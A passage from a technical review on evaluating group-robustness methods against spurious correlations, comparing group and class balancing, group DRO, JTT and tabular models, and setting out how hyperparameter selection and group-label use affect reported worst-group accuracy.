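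### Where balancing fails

Group DRO's lead in the overall average comes entirely from MultiNLI, where it beats the next best method by 8.4 points. On the other three datasets, SUBG averages 82.2%, and RWG and group DRO both average 81.3%.

Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing overcorrects on MultiNLI. Only 7% of its sentence pairs contain a negation word, so a network has to learn other features anyway, and there is little shortcut to remove. SUBG still discards 96% of the data to remove it, whereas group DRO can give the hard groups only as much weight as their losses warrant. Their only direct evidence is a single sentence pair, which they describe as cherry-picked, that group DRO classified correctly and SUBG and RWG did not.

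A later experiment by Hill and colleagues supports part of this explanation. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples while holding the total amount of data constant. On MultiNLI, WGA fell as the groups approached equal size. Since the amount of data stayed the same, balancing the groups must itself have caused some of the drop. They cite Qiao and colleagues (2025), who found that the best mixture for this dataset has more majority than minority examples.

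So a method that uses group labels in training has to be compared with group DRO as well as SUBG and RWG. If it beats SUBG by eight points on MultiNLI, it may only have matched group DRO, which dates from 2019.

The other failure is SUBY, which averages 3.9 points less than ERM and is ten points worse on CivilComments. Idrissi and colleagues recommend against using it and suspect that random subsampling may discard most of the worst group. That explanation fits Waterbirds, where SUBY discards most of the landbirds over water. But it fits CivilComments poorly, because SUBY keeps all 30,515 toxic comments there and roughly 11,600 non-toxic ones that mention an identity, so the drop on that dataset remains unexplained.

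On MultiNLI, the classes are already almost equal in size, so SUBY removes only 309 of 206,175 sentence pairs and should give the same result as ERM. But it scored 2.7 points lower. The two hyperparameter searches drew different random settings and ended on different choices of weight decay and batch size. Evidently, two practically identical methods can differ by nearly three points in this table.

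### Why reweighting needs regularization and subsampling does not

SUBG and RWG give every group the same share of the draws, yet they can produce different classifiers. The reason is easiest to see in logistic regression, a linear classifier, on *separable* data, which some linear boundary can divide without error. Let m(i) be the score that the model gives example i in favour of its correct class, and w(i) the example's weight. Training minimizes

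Σ w(i) × log(1 + exp(−m(i)))

Once every m(i) is positive, training can keep reducing the loss by multiplying all the scores by a growing factor r. For large r, each term is close to

w(i) × exp(−r × m(i)) = exp(−(r × m(i) − ln w(i)))

A weight of 50 always changes the exponent by ln 50, or about 3.9, but r × m(i) grows without limit, so the weights matter less as training continues. Eventually only the examples with the smallest scores count, and the model approaches the *maximum-margin* boundary, the one farthest from the nearest examples on either side.

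Suppose the examples lie on a line, with the nearest landbird at 2 and the nearest waterbird at 6. The maximum-margin boundary is at 4, whether each waterbird counts once or fifty times. If subsampling removes the landbird at 2 and the next nearest is at 1, the boundary moves to 3.5. Reweighting has a lasting effect only if something stops r from growing, such as a penalty on large weights or early stopping.

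Idrissi and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial dataset. It has a core feature that always indicates the class, a spurious feature that agrees with the class 90% of the time, and 1,200 noise features. ERM used the spurious feature for most examples and the noise to memorize the rest. SUBG relied on the core feature. RWG also found a good solution, but only if training stopped at the right moment.

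This argument is a proof only for linear models. For the deep networks, Idrissi and colleagues repeated the model selection with minimal regularization, allowing only models with the weakest penalty (0.0001) and no early stopping. The table gives averages over the four datasets.

| Method | Best WGA | Loss without regularization | Remaining WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUBG | 78.8 | 1.5 | 77.3 |
| RWY | 76.2 | 6.5 | 69.7 |
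| SUBY | 69.6 | 8.5 | 61.1 |
| ERM | 73.5 | 9.4 | 64.1 |
| JTT | 74.1 | 9.9 | 64.2 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 10.3 | 70.2 |
| RWG | 78.4 | 12.0 | 66.4 |

With regularization, SUBG and RWG are within half a point of each other. Without it, SUBG leads RWG by about 11 points and group DRO by 7. SUBY loses 8.5 points when regularization is removed, so subsampling alone doesn't make a model stable. Of the two subsampling methods, only SUBG, which also removes the correlation between class and attribute, stays stable.

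The hyperparameters of the best models are consistent with this. RWG did best with the smallest learning rate on all four datasets, usually with strong weight decay and few epochs. Its best Waterbirds model used weight decay of 1 and stopped after three epochs. A search that leaves out such settings will make RWG look worse than it is. RWY also needs a thorough search because its accuracy can depend heavily on the exact setting. On CivilComments, its best setting scored 68.3% and its fifth best only 52.6%, while the five best settings for RWG were within 0.6 points of each other.

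Idrissi and colleagues also argue that reweighting with early stopping resembles subsampling, because a short run never gets to many of the majority examples. If a group or class has N examples and training makes k random draws from it with replacement, the expected number of different examples seen is

N × (1 − (1 − 1/N)^k)

The paper reports that the best RWG model for CelebA stops after 3 epochs, having seen only 44% of the majority examples. According to the formula, the model sees 44% after one epoch and 83% after three. Half of the 162,770 draws per epoch are images of people without blond hair, so k is 81,385 per epoch, and N, the number of such images, is 138,503. The paper's list of best hyperparameters puts the average stopping point at 6.2 epochs, by which time the model has seen 97% of them.

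On the other datasets, the selected RWG models had seen between 64% and 74% of the largest group. SUBG keeps 1.6% of that group on Waterbirds and 8.6% on CivilComments. Early-stopped reweighting therefore resembles subsampling much less than a reader might infer from the 44%. Stopping early probably matters more because it limits repetition. By epoch 6.2, the CelebA model has seen each blond man about 180 times.

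### Class balancing in long training runs

Idrissi and colleagues tested deep networks with a wide hyperparameter search and early stopping at the best epoch. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) tested class balancing with standard hyperparameters and no early stopping. They fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2, a more recent image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on CivilComments. They trained until the training loss was close to zero, which on CelebA took about three times as many steps as usual, and repeated each run with three random seeds.

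On CelebA and CivilComments, balancing the classes either by sampling the rare class more often or by giving its examples more weight in the loss raised worst-group accuracy at first. Worst-group accuracy then collapsed, and the final models were no better than those trained without class balancing. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting to the smallest group in the rare class, such as blond men, whose few examples get extra weight throughout training. Well-tuned early stopping seemed to prevent it.

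Their results qualify the advice never to use SUBY. It was the best of the class-balancing techniques on CelebA but reduced WGA on Waterbirds. They trace the difference to whether the larger class contains a small group, as it does in Waterbirds (landbirds over water) but not in CelebA. Counting the examples in each group can therefore predict which technique will reduce WGA, but someone without group labels can't do this and has to run both.

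LaBonte and colleagues also propose a compromise, *mixture balancing*, which discards part of the larger class to reach a ratio such as 2:1 and then draws the two classes equally often. On Waterbirds, a 2:1 mixture would keep about 111 landbirds over water, twice as many as SUBY, and repeat each waterbird less often than RWY does. This mixture reached 81.1%, against 79.9% for RWY. On CivilComments, a 3:1 mixture was the best option at 77.6%. On CelebA, SUBY stayed ahead with 74.1%. The mixture ratio is one more hyperparameter to tune, so this baseline needs its share of the search budget.

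Tuning also matters a great deal. Plain ERM in the 2021 comparison reached 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, both higher than the best class-balanced result here, even though it used an older network. The searches and stopping rules differ too much for an exact comparison, but an untuned balanced model clearly can't replace tuned ERM as a baseline.

Baseline scores also depend on the network. LaBonte and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-V2 models with 3.4 to 88 million parameters and BERT models with 4.4 to 109 million. With a suitable form of class balancing, larger models generally had higher WGA. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable form, increasing model size made little difference to WGA or lowered it. When they switched to two other image networks, the balancing techniques ranked much the same, but their scores changed. A new method tested on a large network therefore needs baselines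 run on that same network rather than figures copied from ResNet-50 experiments.

### Reruns from 2025 and 2026

Hill and colleagues (2025) confirmed the collapse with ResNet-50 and BERT, and found that it extends to group balancing. Group reweighting, whether by sampling small groups more often or by giving their examples a larger loss weight, lost much of its WGA during training on CelebA and CivilComments. On MultiNLI only the loss-weighted version collapsed, so the two versions are not interchangeable. Group subsampling avoided the collapse and did well on Waterbirds, where class subsampling fails. This agrees with the 2021 regularization test. The study is not a fully independent check on the 2024 work, because all four researchers also worked on that paper.

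A more independent test comes from medical and online text. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers trained on documents from two sources, such as two hospitals, with the source as the attribute. They built training sets in which positive cases were about four times as common in one source as in the other, then reversed the ratio in the test set. They kept classes and sources equally common overall, so class balancing could not help and resampling had to equalize the four class-source groups. They tried 16 random hyperparameter settings for each of 18 methods, then ran each method's best setting with five seeds.

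| Method | Drug abuse in clinical notes | Mortality from clinical notes | Hate speech | Average WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Group DRO | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| JTT | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| DFR | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Upsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Downsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

The two resampling baselines had the highest averages of all 18 methods. Most of their lead comes from the mortality and hate speech data; on the drug abuse data, several other methods also reached 0.87. Tan and colleagues suggest that discarding data can work better than repeating it, but their evidence is a difference of 0.03 on hate speech, where the standard deviations are 0.04 and 0.05. The advantage of resampling over ERM and group DRO is much better supported. Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern on three further datasets.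 One was MultiNLI, but the attribute was the genre of the text, so the result does not test group DRO's lead when the attribute is negation words.

Papers that propose new methods have also begun to include group balancing in their comparison tables. *ProME*, for example, lists RWG alongside group DRO among the methods that use group labels in training.

### Tabular data: tree ensembles, and now pretrained models

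For data in rows and columns, such as census or credit records, the strongest simple baseline may be an ensemble of decision trees. *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) compared 17 kinds of model on eight such datasets, with more than 340,000 configurations. Four were tree ensembles: random forests and three versions of gradient boosting, which adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The others included seven robust training methods (group DRO among them), three methods designed to make predictions fairer, and ordinary baselines such as logistic regression. The robust methods all trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a basic neural network.

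The tree ensembles matched or beat the other methods, although their training took no account of groups. On three of the four largest datasets, XGBoost, a widely used form of gradient boosting, had significantly higher overall accuracy and WGA than group DRO and a related robust method.

Two methods reached a higher maximum WGA than any tree ensemble, each on one dataset. DORO CVaR, a robust method that concentrates on the examples with the highest loss but ignores likely outliers, did so on the Adult census data, and a fairness method did so on Communities and Crime, a dataset of US communities. Neither difference was statistically significant, and both came with some loss of overall accuracy. The fairness method also used gradient-boosted trees as its underlying model, so its result is not evidence against trees. Communities and Crime has only 1,994 rows, about 200 of them in the test set,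 so the test was unlikely to detect a moderate difference in either direction.

The study by Gardner and colleagues has limits as evidence about the methods in this field. It defines groups by two personal attributes, usually race and sex, without the class. A model can therefore do well on a group by getting its common class right and its rare class wrong, an error that WGA over class-attribute groups would expose. The study also compares the best results from each search, although the searches differed in size. And as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, it can't separate the effect of the training objective from that of the model, because the robust methods used MLPs. For a new objective on an MLP, comparison with ERM on the same MLP shows whether the objective helps, and comparison with the tree ensemble shows whether the result is worth using.

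Trees take little compute to tune, which is a strong reason to include them in any case. On the largest dataset, 12,000 XGBoost configurations took one day on a CPU, or about seven seconds each. A search of 3,250 configurations for one robust method took 58 days of GPU time, or about 26 minutes each.

Tree ensembles have lost their clear lead in average performance since 2022. TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on millions of synthetic tables, takes a labelled training table (the *context*) as input and predicts new rows without further training. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), it averaged 0.854 over 49 classification datasets, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost (95% interval for the difference 0.010 to 0.047).

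It is less clear whether TabPFN is also better for the worst group. In *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026) added an artificial feature whose correlation with the class was reversed at test time. On a small heart disease dataset, TabPFN kept an accuracy of 87%, while a random forest fell to 68%. The forest did better on data about law students, with 56% to TabPFN's 21%, and was two points ahead on Adult. These are average accuracies, and the forest had fixed settings, so the experiment doesn't establish which model would have the higher WGA in a tuned comparison.

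Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, show that TabPFN can fail badly on rare groups. In their simulation, two majority groups made up 90% of the context and two minority groups the other 10%. On a test set with equal groups, TabPFN's average accuracy across groups was about 66%, but its worst-group accuracy was only about 31%. TabPFN predicts by giving each context row a weight and adding up the weights for each class. Rows from an example's own group received 97% of the weight for a typical majority example but only 23% for a typical minority example. Kim and colleagues improve this by retraining a small part of the network. When group labels are available, a simpler baseline would be to balance the groups in the context, as SUBG does for training data.

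### A minimum set of baselines

The required baselines depend on which labels the new method uses. A method that trains without group labels should not have to beat SUBG, which uses them, but the table can still include SUBG as a reference point.

| Group labels available in | Images and text | Additional baselines for tabular data |
|---|---|---|
| Training and validation | Tuned ERM, SUBY, RWY, SUBG, RWG and group DRO | Gradient-boosted trees and TabPFN, both with and without group balancing |
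| Validation only | Tuned ERM, SUBY and RWY; also DFR if the new method fits any weights on the validation data | Gradient-boosted trees and TabPFN, both with and without class balancing |
| Neither | Tuned ERM, SUBY and RWY | Gradient-boosted trees and TabPFN, both with and without class balancing |

Gardner and colleagues did not build group balancing into their tree ensembles, so their results don't cover the balanced versions, but these take only a few seconds per run. On datasets with equal classes, such as MultiNLI, a single class-balanced run is enough.

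The subsampling baselines should draw a new random subset for every seed, because their results vary with the choice of examples. For the reweighting baselines, the hyperparameter search needs to include small learning rates and strong penalties, and validation worst-group accuracy should be measured after every epoch if group labels allow it. If only the final epoch is recorded, a reader can't tell whether reweighting failed on the dataset or worked at first and then collapsed.

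## Choosing hyperparameters and stopping points, and declaring the group labels used

Running the baselines produces far more models than anyone can report. On Waterbirds, Idrissi and colleagues searched 18,000 combinations of hyperparameter setting and epoch for each method. They published the score of one model per method, and choosing that model by worst-group accuracy on the validation set required a group label for every validation example.

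A method that needs no group labels in training may still need tens of thousands of them for validation. The validation sets contain 1,199 images in Waterbirds (25% of the size of the training set), 19,867 images in CelebA (12%) and 82,462 sentence pairs in MultiNLI (40%).

### A precedent from domain generalization

Researchers met this problem earlier in domain generalization, where a model trains on data from several sources, or domains, such as photographs and sketches, and must then classify data from a domain it has never seen. Validation data from the new domain would make tuning easy, but by assumption none is available. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, therefore argued that a method is incomplete without a way to select a model. The training objective alone doesn't determine which of the many trained models to use.

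DomainBed is a test bed with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three selection rules. Two of the rules use only data from the training domains. The third uses data from the test domain and is called an oracle because it relies on information that would be missing in practice. When all the algorithms were implemented and tuned with the same care, plain ERM performed as well as the best published methods.

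Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is a slightly easier case. The validation set usually contains the minority groups and lacks only the labels that identify them. A researcher can pay for those labels, so selecting by validation WGA is legitimate as long as the paper accounts for the cost of labelling.

### The cost of selecting by average accuracy

Idrissi and colleagues measured how much their seven methods depend on these labels by repeating the selection with average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels. The table shows test WGA averaged over the four standard datasets.

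| Method | Group labels in training | Selection by validation WGA | Selection by average accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBG | Yes | 78.8 | 68.4 | 10.4 |
| RWY | No | 76.2 | 63.1 | 13.1 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5 | 65.6 | 14.9 |
| ERM | No | 73.5 | 57.9 | 15.6 |
| RWG | Yes | 78.4 | 61.2 | 17.2 |
| JTT | No | 74.1 | 54.4 | 19.7 |
| SUBY | No | 69.6 | 45.2 | 24.4 |

Every method loses more than ten points, and their ranking changes. SUBG overtakes group DRO, and JTT goes from 0.6 points ahead of ERM to 3.5 points behind it. ERM with group labels only in validation scores 73.5%, while the best method with group labels only in training scores 68.4%. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter more for model selection than for training.

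The group sizes in CelebA explain why selecting models by average accuracy works so badly. Only 182 of the 19,867 validation images show blond men. Raising accuracy on those images by 30 points would add less than 0.3 points to the average, and a drop of a third of a point on people without blond hair would cancel that gain. Someone who selects by average accuracy will therefore tend to reject models that improve the worst group.

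Still, selecting models by average accuracy poorly represents what a researcher can do without group labels, because average accuracy does not separate results by class, even though class labels are always available.

### The cost of selecting by worst-class accuracy

Yang and colleagues tested rules that use the class labels. Their benchmark covers 20 algorithms, including ERM, group DRO, JTT, DFR and several methods for imbalanced classes. It uses 12 datasets (six image, two text and four medical). For each algorithm and dataset, they tried 16 random hyperparameter settings, picked the best on validation data and reran it with three random seeds. In all, they trained more than 10,000 models.

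Their selection experiment concerns only the stopping point. For each trained model, they looked up the test WGA at the point in training where a given validation quantity peaked. They compared it with that of an oracle that stops where test WGA is highest. The table gives the average number of points lost relative to the oracle.

| Stop at the | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Waterbirds | Average over six datasets | Average over all twelve |
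|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Highest balanced accuracy | 4.4 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Smallest gap between class accuracies | 6.1 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 18.6 | 13.7 | 3.7 | 7.2 | 15.0 | 10.2 |

Balanced accuracy is the unweighted mean of the class accuracies. Worst-class accuracy did better than every other rule on 10 of the 12 datasets. On the six datasets that Yang and colleagues chose for their main table, it lost 1.8 points, while overall accuracy lost 15.0.

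The contrast is usually smaller than it is on those six datasets. On the other six, worst-class accuracy fell by about 2.9 points and overall accuracy by about 5.3. Much of the 15.0-point drop comes from CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset where overall accuracy fell by 30.9 points. About 90% of its images belong to one class, so a model can have high overall accuracy while missing most of the rare class.

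The two studies are consistent. Both found that selecting by average accuracy lowers WGA, and Idrissi and colleagues did not test selection by worst-class accuracy. But the sizes of the losses are not comparable. Idrissi and colleagues chose hyperparameters as well as stopping points, and measured the loss relative to selection by validation WGA, which a researcher with group labels can carry out. Yang and colleagues chose only the stopping point in this experiment, and measured the loss relative to a test-set oracle, which nobody can use honestly. They also cite the earlier work for a loss of over 20%, but only SUBY lost that much in that work.

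### What happens when the rule also chooses the hyperparameters

The appendix to Yang and colleagues' paper allows a closer comparison. It reports results after selection by validation WGA and after selection by worst-class accuracy, and here the selection rule also chooses the hyperparameters. Neither set of results uses group labels in training, so methods that would normally balance groups balance classes instead. Each cell below shows test WGA after selection by validation WGA on the left and after selection by worst-class accuracy on the right.

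| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 / 69.1 | 57.6 / 57.6 | 63.2 / 63.2 | 69.5 / 66.4 |
| Class resampling | 70.0 / 70.0 | 82.2 / 74.1 | 68.2 / 61.0 | 67.5 / 66.8 |
| Class reweighting | 72.5 / 71.9 | 81.5 / 69.6 | 69.9 / 59.3 | 67.8 / 64.2 |
| JTT | 71.0 / 71.2 | 66.0 / 48.3 | 64.3 / 51.0 | 68.4 / 65.1 |

Selecting models without validation group labels lowers worst-group accuracy by about 5 points on CelebA and on CivilComments, 4 on MultiNLI and almost nothing on Waterbirds, averaged over the 16 methods other than DFR. (DFR also fits weights on validation data, so more than selection may change for it.) Yang and colleagues report an average loss of less than two points over all 12 datasets, but two of those datasets have no group labels, so the two selection rules are equivalent there and the loss is zero by construction.

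When models are selected without validation group labels, ERM's worst-group accuracy hardly changes, while the methods meant to improve on it lose a great deal. Their gains therefore depend on the selection rule. Class reweighting beats ERM on CivilComments by 6.7 points with validation group labels but trails it by 3.9 without them. On CelebA, JTT goes from 8.4 points ahead of ERM to 9.3 points behind. JTT's score with the labels has a standard deviation of 11.9 points over three seeds, so its lead is uncertain. Its deficit without them is much more certain, because both methods' standard deviations are below two points.

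### Where class labels cannot replace group labels

Class reweighting on CelebA shows how selection by worst-class accuracy goes wrong. About 13.3% of the test images show blond people, so we can calculate the two class accuracies from the overall and balanced accuracies that Yang and colleagues publish.

| Selection by | Blond | Not blond | Worst class | Blond men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation WGA | about 96% | about 91% | about 91% | 81.5% |
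| Worst-class accuracy | about 94% | about 94% | about 94% | 69.6% |

The model with 94% accuracy on both classes has the higher worst-class accuracy, but its accuracy on blond men is 12 points lower. To classify more blond men correctly, a model has to predict "blond" more readily than is best for the classes as a whole. Blond men make up only 6% of the blond validation images, so classifying more of them correctly barely raises class accuracy.

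On CivilComments, the error seems to run the other way. Selecting by worst-class accuracy led to a class-reweighted model with lower overall accuracy (80.6% instead of 83.1%) but higher balanced accuracy (81.3% instead of 80.7%). Most comments are non-toxic, so the model must have labeled more comments toxic. Its worst group may then be non-toxic comments that mention some identity, which class averages would not reveal.

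The rule should be weakest where the classes are equally common and equally hard but the groups within them differ in size. Suppose each of two classes has 95% of its examples in a majority group. Model A gets 96% of the majority and 40% of the minority right in both classes, and model B gets 92% and 80%. The class accuracies are

A: 0.95 × 96 + 0.05 × 40 = 93.2
B: 0.95 × 92 + 0.05 × 80 = 91.4

Worst-class, balanced and average accuracy all favour A, although B's worst-group accuracy is twice as high. No rule based on class labels can prevent this, because they contain no information about who is in the minority.

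MultiNLI comes close to this situation. Its classes are equal in size, and only 2% of the entailment pairs and 3% of the neutral pairs contain a negation word. In the stopping experiment, stopping on worst-class accuracy beat stopping on overall accuracy by less than two points on MultiNLI, the smallest gain on any of the four standard datasets. When worst-class accuracy was also used to choose the hyperparameters, some methods lost far more than the average of 4 points. CVaRDRO, which concentrates on the training examples with the highest loss, fell from 63.0% to 48.2%.

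The loss on Waterbirds is only 0.1 points mainly because the validation set has balanced backgrounds, which gives the minority groups a large influence on class accuracy. If the validation set were as skewed as the training set, waterbirds over land would make up 5% of the waterbird class instead of 50%, and the loss would probably be larger.

### One baseline with two scores

Idrissi and colleagues report a WGA of 79.7% for ERM on CelebA, while Yang and colleagues report 57.6%. Both used a pretrained ResNet-50 on the same data split and selected models by validation WGA.

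The selection rule can explain only a small part of the difference. In Yang and colleagues' pipeline, ERM scores 57.6% with either validation rule and 62.6% with the test-set oracle. Even the oracle leaves a gap of 17 points. The searches differed in several other ways:

| | Idrissi and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Settings tried | 50, with five runs each | 16, then three runs of the best one |
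| Learning rate | 0.00001, 0.0001 or 0.001 | 0.0001 to 0.01 |
| Weight decay | 0.0001 to 1 | Not among the values searched |
| Batch size | 2 to 128 | 64 to 128 |
| Training length on CelebA | 60 epochs | 30,000 steps, or about 12 to 24 epochs |

Idrissi and colleagues' best ERM model used a learning rate of 0.0001, weight decay of 0.1 and a batch size of 128, and its training stopped after about 40 epochs. In the other study, this learning rate was at the very edge of the search range, weight decay was not tuned, and training ended well before epoch 40.

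Nobody has changed these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most. Weight decay is an obvious candidate, but it can't be the full explanation, because a penalty of 0.1 lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA to 37.8% in Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 experiments. The effect of weight decay evidently depends on the other settings.

The ERM scores on Waterbirds show a similar gap, with 85.5% in one study and 69.1% in the other. Idrissi and colleagues' best ERM model on Waterbirds used a batch size of four, far below the other study's minimum of 64. On MultiNLI, the two ERM scores differ by less than two points (67.6% and 69.5%).

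How well ERM is tuned strongly affects how much any other method appears to gain. In Idrissi and colleagues' study, sampling all groups with equal frequency improves on ERM by 4.6 points on CelebA (84.3% against 79.7%). In Yang and colleagues' oracle results, the same kind of resampling gains 24.8 points (87.4% against 62.6%). The resampled models are only about three points apart, so most of the extra gain comes from the weaker ERM. A fair selection rule does not help if the hyperparameter search leaves out the settings at which the baseline performs well.

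### Inferred groups, and groups with no examples

If class labels aren't enough and group labels are unavailable, a method can try to infer the groups. Tsirigotis and colleagues, whose uLA method appears in the opening section, argue that most methods designed to work without group labels still depend on group information in two hidden ways. They generally need validation group labels for model selection to reach their published scores, and they assume that every combination of class and attribute occurs in the training data.

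To test that assumption, they built a task from MPI3D, a collection of images of simple objects on a robot arm. They removed some combinations of attribute values from the training set but kept every individual value. On this task, existing methods of this kind did not improve on ERM.

Methods that reweight or resample can't give more weight to a group that has no training examples. For example, JTT's error set can't contain a waterbird over land if the training set has none. Group DRO and SUBG have the same limitation, even with perfect labels. If the validation set also lacks the group, validation WGA is the minimum over the remaining groups, and it may be high even if the model does badly on the missing one. uLA doesn't need examples of the missing group because it adjusts the class scores on the examples it has. Tsirigotis and colleagues report that it improved on ERM in this task.

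Because uLA also selects models by its proxy for the attribute, the result depends on what the proxy tracks. If it tracks the background in Waterbirds, selection resembles selection by WGA, but if it tracks something else, such as image brightness, the selected model may be robust to the wrong attribute. The proxy also has its own settings, and tuning them with group labels would make the method depend on those labels again.

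A different kind of inferred group appears in work by Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*. Their classifier grows like a tree. After each round of training, the examples that it classified correctly go to an "easy" branch of their class and the others go to a "hard" branch, and the next round trains the network to predict the branch as well as the class. To decide how deep the tree should be, they sort the validation examples by the branch that the network predicts for them and take the lowest accuracy over these branches. They call this *pseudo worst-group accuracy*. They stop adding levels when it falls below the best value so far, p, by more than

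1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where n is the number of validation examples in the worst branch. With p = 0.85 and n = 100, the tolerance is 7 points, so only a clear drop ends the process.

The criterion uses no group labels, and Garg and colleagues report that it follows true WGA closely on their benchmarks. Using it elsewhere calls for caution because it measures precision. Each branch belongs to one class, so accuracy within a predicted waterbird branch, for example, is the share of examples placed there that really are waterbirds, whereas WGA measures the share of real waterbirds in a group that the model finds. Yang and colleagues found that stopping at the highest per-class precision lost 9.8 points of WGA on average, about as much as stopping at the highest overall accuracy. The criterion divides examples more finely, into four branches rather than two classes, which may be why it does better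 in Garg and colleagues' tests.

The inferred groups may also be inaccurate. Garg and colleagues calculate that about 72% of the first round's errors on Waterbirds should come from the minority groups, assuming that the network's prediction matches the background 98% of the time. But more than half of JTT's error set for this dataset came from a majority group, which suggests that the true minority share can be much lower.

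### How recent papers select and compare models

Papers from 2025 and 2026 use quite different selection protocols. None is fair in every respect, so a reader has to check which kind of unfairness affects the claim.

Many papers use group labels for model selection with every method, as *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* does to test its method, SCER. This is fair for methods that will have a group-labelled validation set in practice. If they won't, JTT's results on CelebA suggest that scores obtained this way can be more than 17 points too high.

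The main image table in the SCER paper takes several baseline scores from Yang and colleagues, and the figures for ERM and group DRO match their results with the test-set oracle. Oracle scores are higher than a researcher could get from validation data, so they make these baselines harder to beat. Using them is conservative if SCER's own models were selected with validation data alone. But the ERM scores, 69.1% on Waterbirds and 62.6% on CelebA, come from the narrower search, which makes this baseline far too easy to beat. SCER leads ERM on CelebA by 28.8 points in the table, but would lead Idrissi and colleagues' ERM by 11.7.

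Garg and colleagues' results table has separate columns for group labels in training and in validation, and stars mark the scores taken from earlier papers. More papers should label their results this clearly, but labelling doesn't make the copied scores comparable. The table lists JTT at 81.1% on CelebA, while reruns with validation group labels gave 75.6% in Idrissi and colleagues' study and 66.0% in Yang and colleagues'. The choice of source can change a method's apparent gain over JTT by 15 points.

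Equal automated search is a better basis for comparison. Tan and colleagues, for example, gave each of 18 methods 16 random settings. This prevents authors from lavishing attention on their own method. Equal numbers of trials do not mean equal chances, however. If a fraction q of the search space works well, the chance that k random trials include at least one good setting is

1 − (1 − q)^k

With q = 10%, a search of 16 trials succeeds 81% of the time and one of 50 trials 99.5% of the time. If a method has an extra hyperparameter and only a third of its values work, q falls to 3.3%, and the success rates fall to 42% and 82%. JTT has two extra hyperparameters, so a small equal budget puts it at a disadvantage against ERM. Someone who has to tune on a small budget may consider the comparison fair, since difficulty of tuning is a real drawback, but the result is weak evidence of the method's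 best performance.

Another option is to use fixed hyperparameters and report the last epoch, much as LaBonte and colleagues did in their long training runs. This avoids disputes over the selection rule, and the final scores show whether a method is stable. The protocol favours group subsampling over reweighting, which depends much more on early stopping. Fixed settings can also depend on group labels without this being obvious. Liu and colleagues chose JTT's 60 epochs and factor of 100 for Waterbirds by validation WGA, so a later paper that adopts these values benefits from the validation group labels even if it uses none itself.

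Selecting every method by mean validation accuracy avoids group labels and is easy to reproduce. It also penalizes methods that trade some average accuracy for better worst-group accuracy, as most of them are designed to do. The 2021 figures suggest that it lowers worst-group accuracy by 10 to 24 points and changes the ranking. If a new method wins under this protocol, the reason may be that its average and worst-group accuracies peak at about the same time. That is useful to someone without group labels, but it is a narrower advantage than better worst-group accuracy in general.

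### A procedure for each label setting

Some steps are the same in every case. Before training, the researcher writes down the selection rule, the search ranges and the number of trials, and checks that the ranges include the settings that worked best for ERM and the balancing baselines in earlier studies. If the best setting is at the edge of a range, the range was too narrow, and the search should continue beyond it. The researcher does not use the test set until selection is over. During training, the code saves validation accuracy after every epoch for every class and, where group labels exist, for every group. The researcher can then repeat the selection under another rule without a new search. If that leads to a different setting, only that setting needs to be run with more seeds.

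*With group labels in training and validation*, validation WGA should determine the hyperparameters and stopping point for every method, including ERM and any other method that doesn't use group labels in training. This choice can be noisy because the lowest group accuracy may rest on very few examples, as the next section explains. If a method needs group labels only in validation, a note beside its score should state this, because the method used fewer labels than group DRO.

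*With group labels in validation only*, researchers should again use validation WGA to select hyperparameters and stopping points for every method. If the new method fits any weights on the validation data, they should split those data, fit on one part and select on the other, and give DFR the same split. They should then repeat the selection with worst-class accuracy and report the result in a second column. If the method's lead over ERM disappears under this second selection, as JTT's did on CelebA, the paper can claim a gain only for users who have a validation set with group labels.

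*With no group labels*, nobody should look at a group label before the final test. This rule also covers labels that informed earlier decisions. Default settings should come from other datasets, not from papers that used worst-group accuracy to tune on the same dataset. On Waterbirds, a random fifth of the training set should replace the official, balanced validation set.

In this last setting, if the classes differ clearly in size or difficulty, every method should be selected by worst-class accuracy. If they are about equal, as in MultiNLI, worst-class accuracy adds little information beyond average accuracy, and a proxy such as uLA's may do better. The proxy must be fixed before anyone sees test results, and ERM must go through the same selection as the new method. Otherwise, gains from the proxy are counted as gains from the new method.

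The paper can then declare its use of group labels decision by decision, since a single phrase such as "no group labels in training" leaves most of these open:

| Decision | How group labels can affect it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | They set the weights of the examples | Group DRO |
| Fitting on held-out data | They balance the data for the last layer | DFR |
| Hyperparameters and stopping point | They are needed to compute validation WGA | JTT |
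| Default settings and search ranges | An earlier paper tuned them by WGA on the same dataset | JTT's published settings for Waterbirds |
| Make-up of the validation set | Its makers used them to balance the groups | Waterbirds |
| Choice of proxy | Someone compared proxies by WGA | A proxy tuned on labelled groups |

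## Measuring the noise that small groups add to selection and test results

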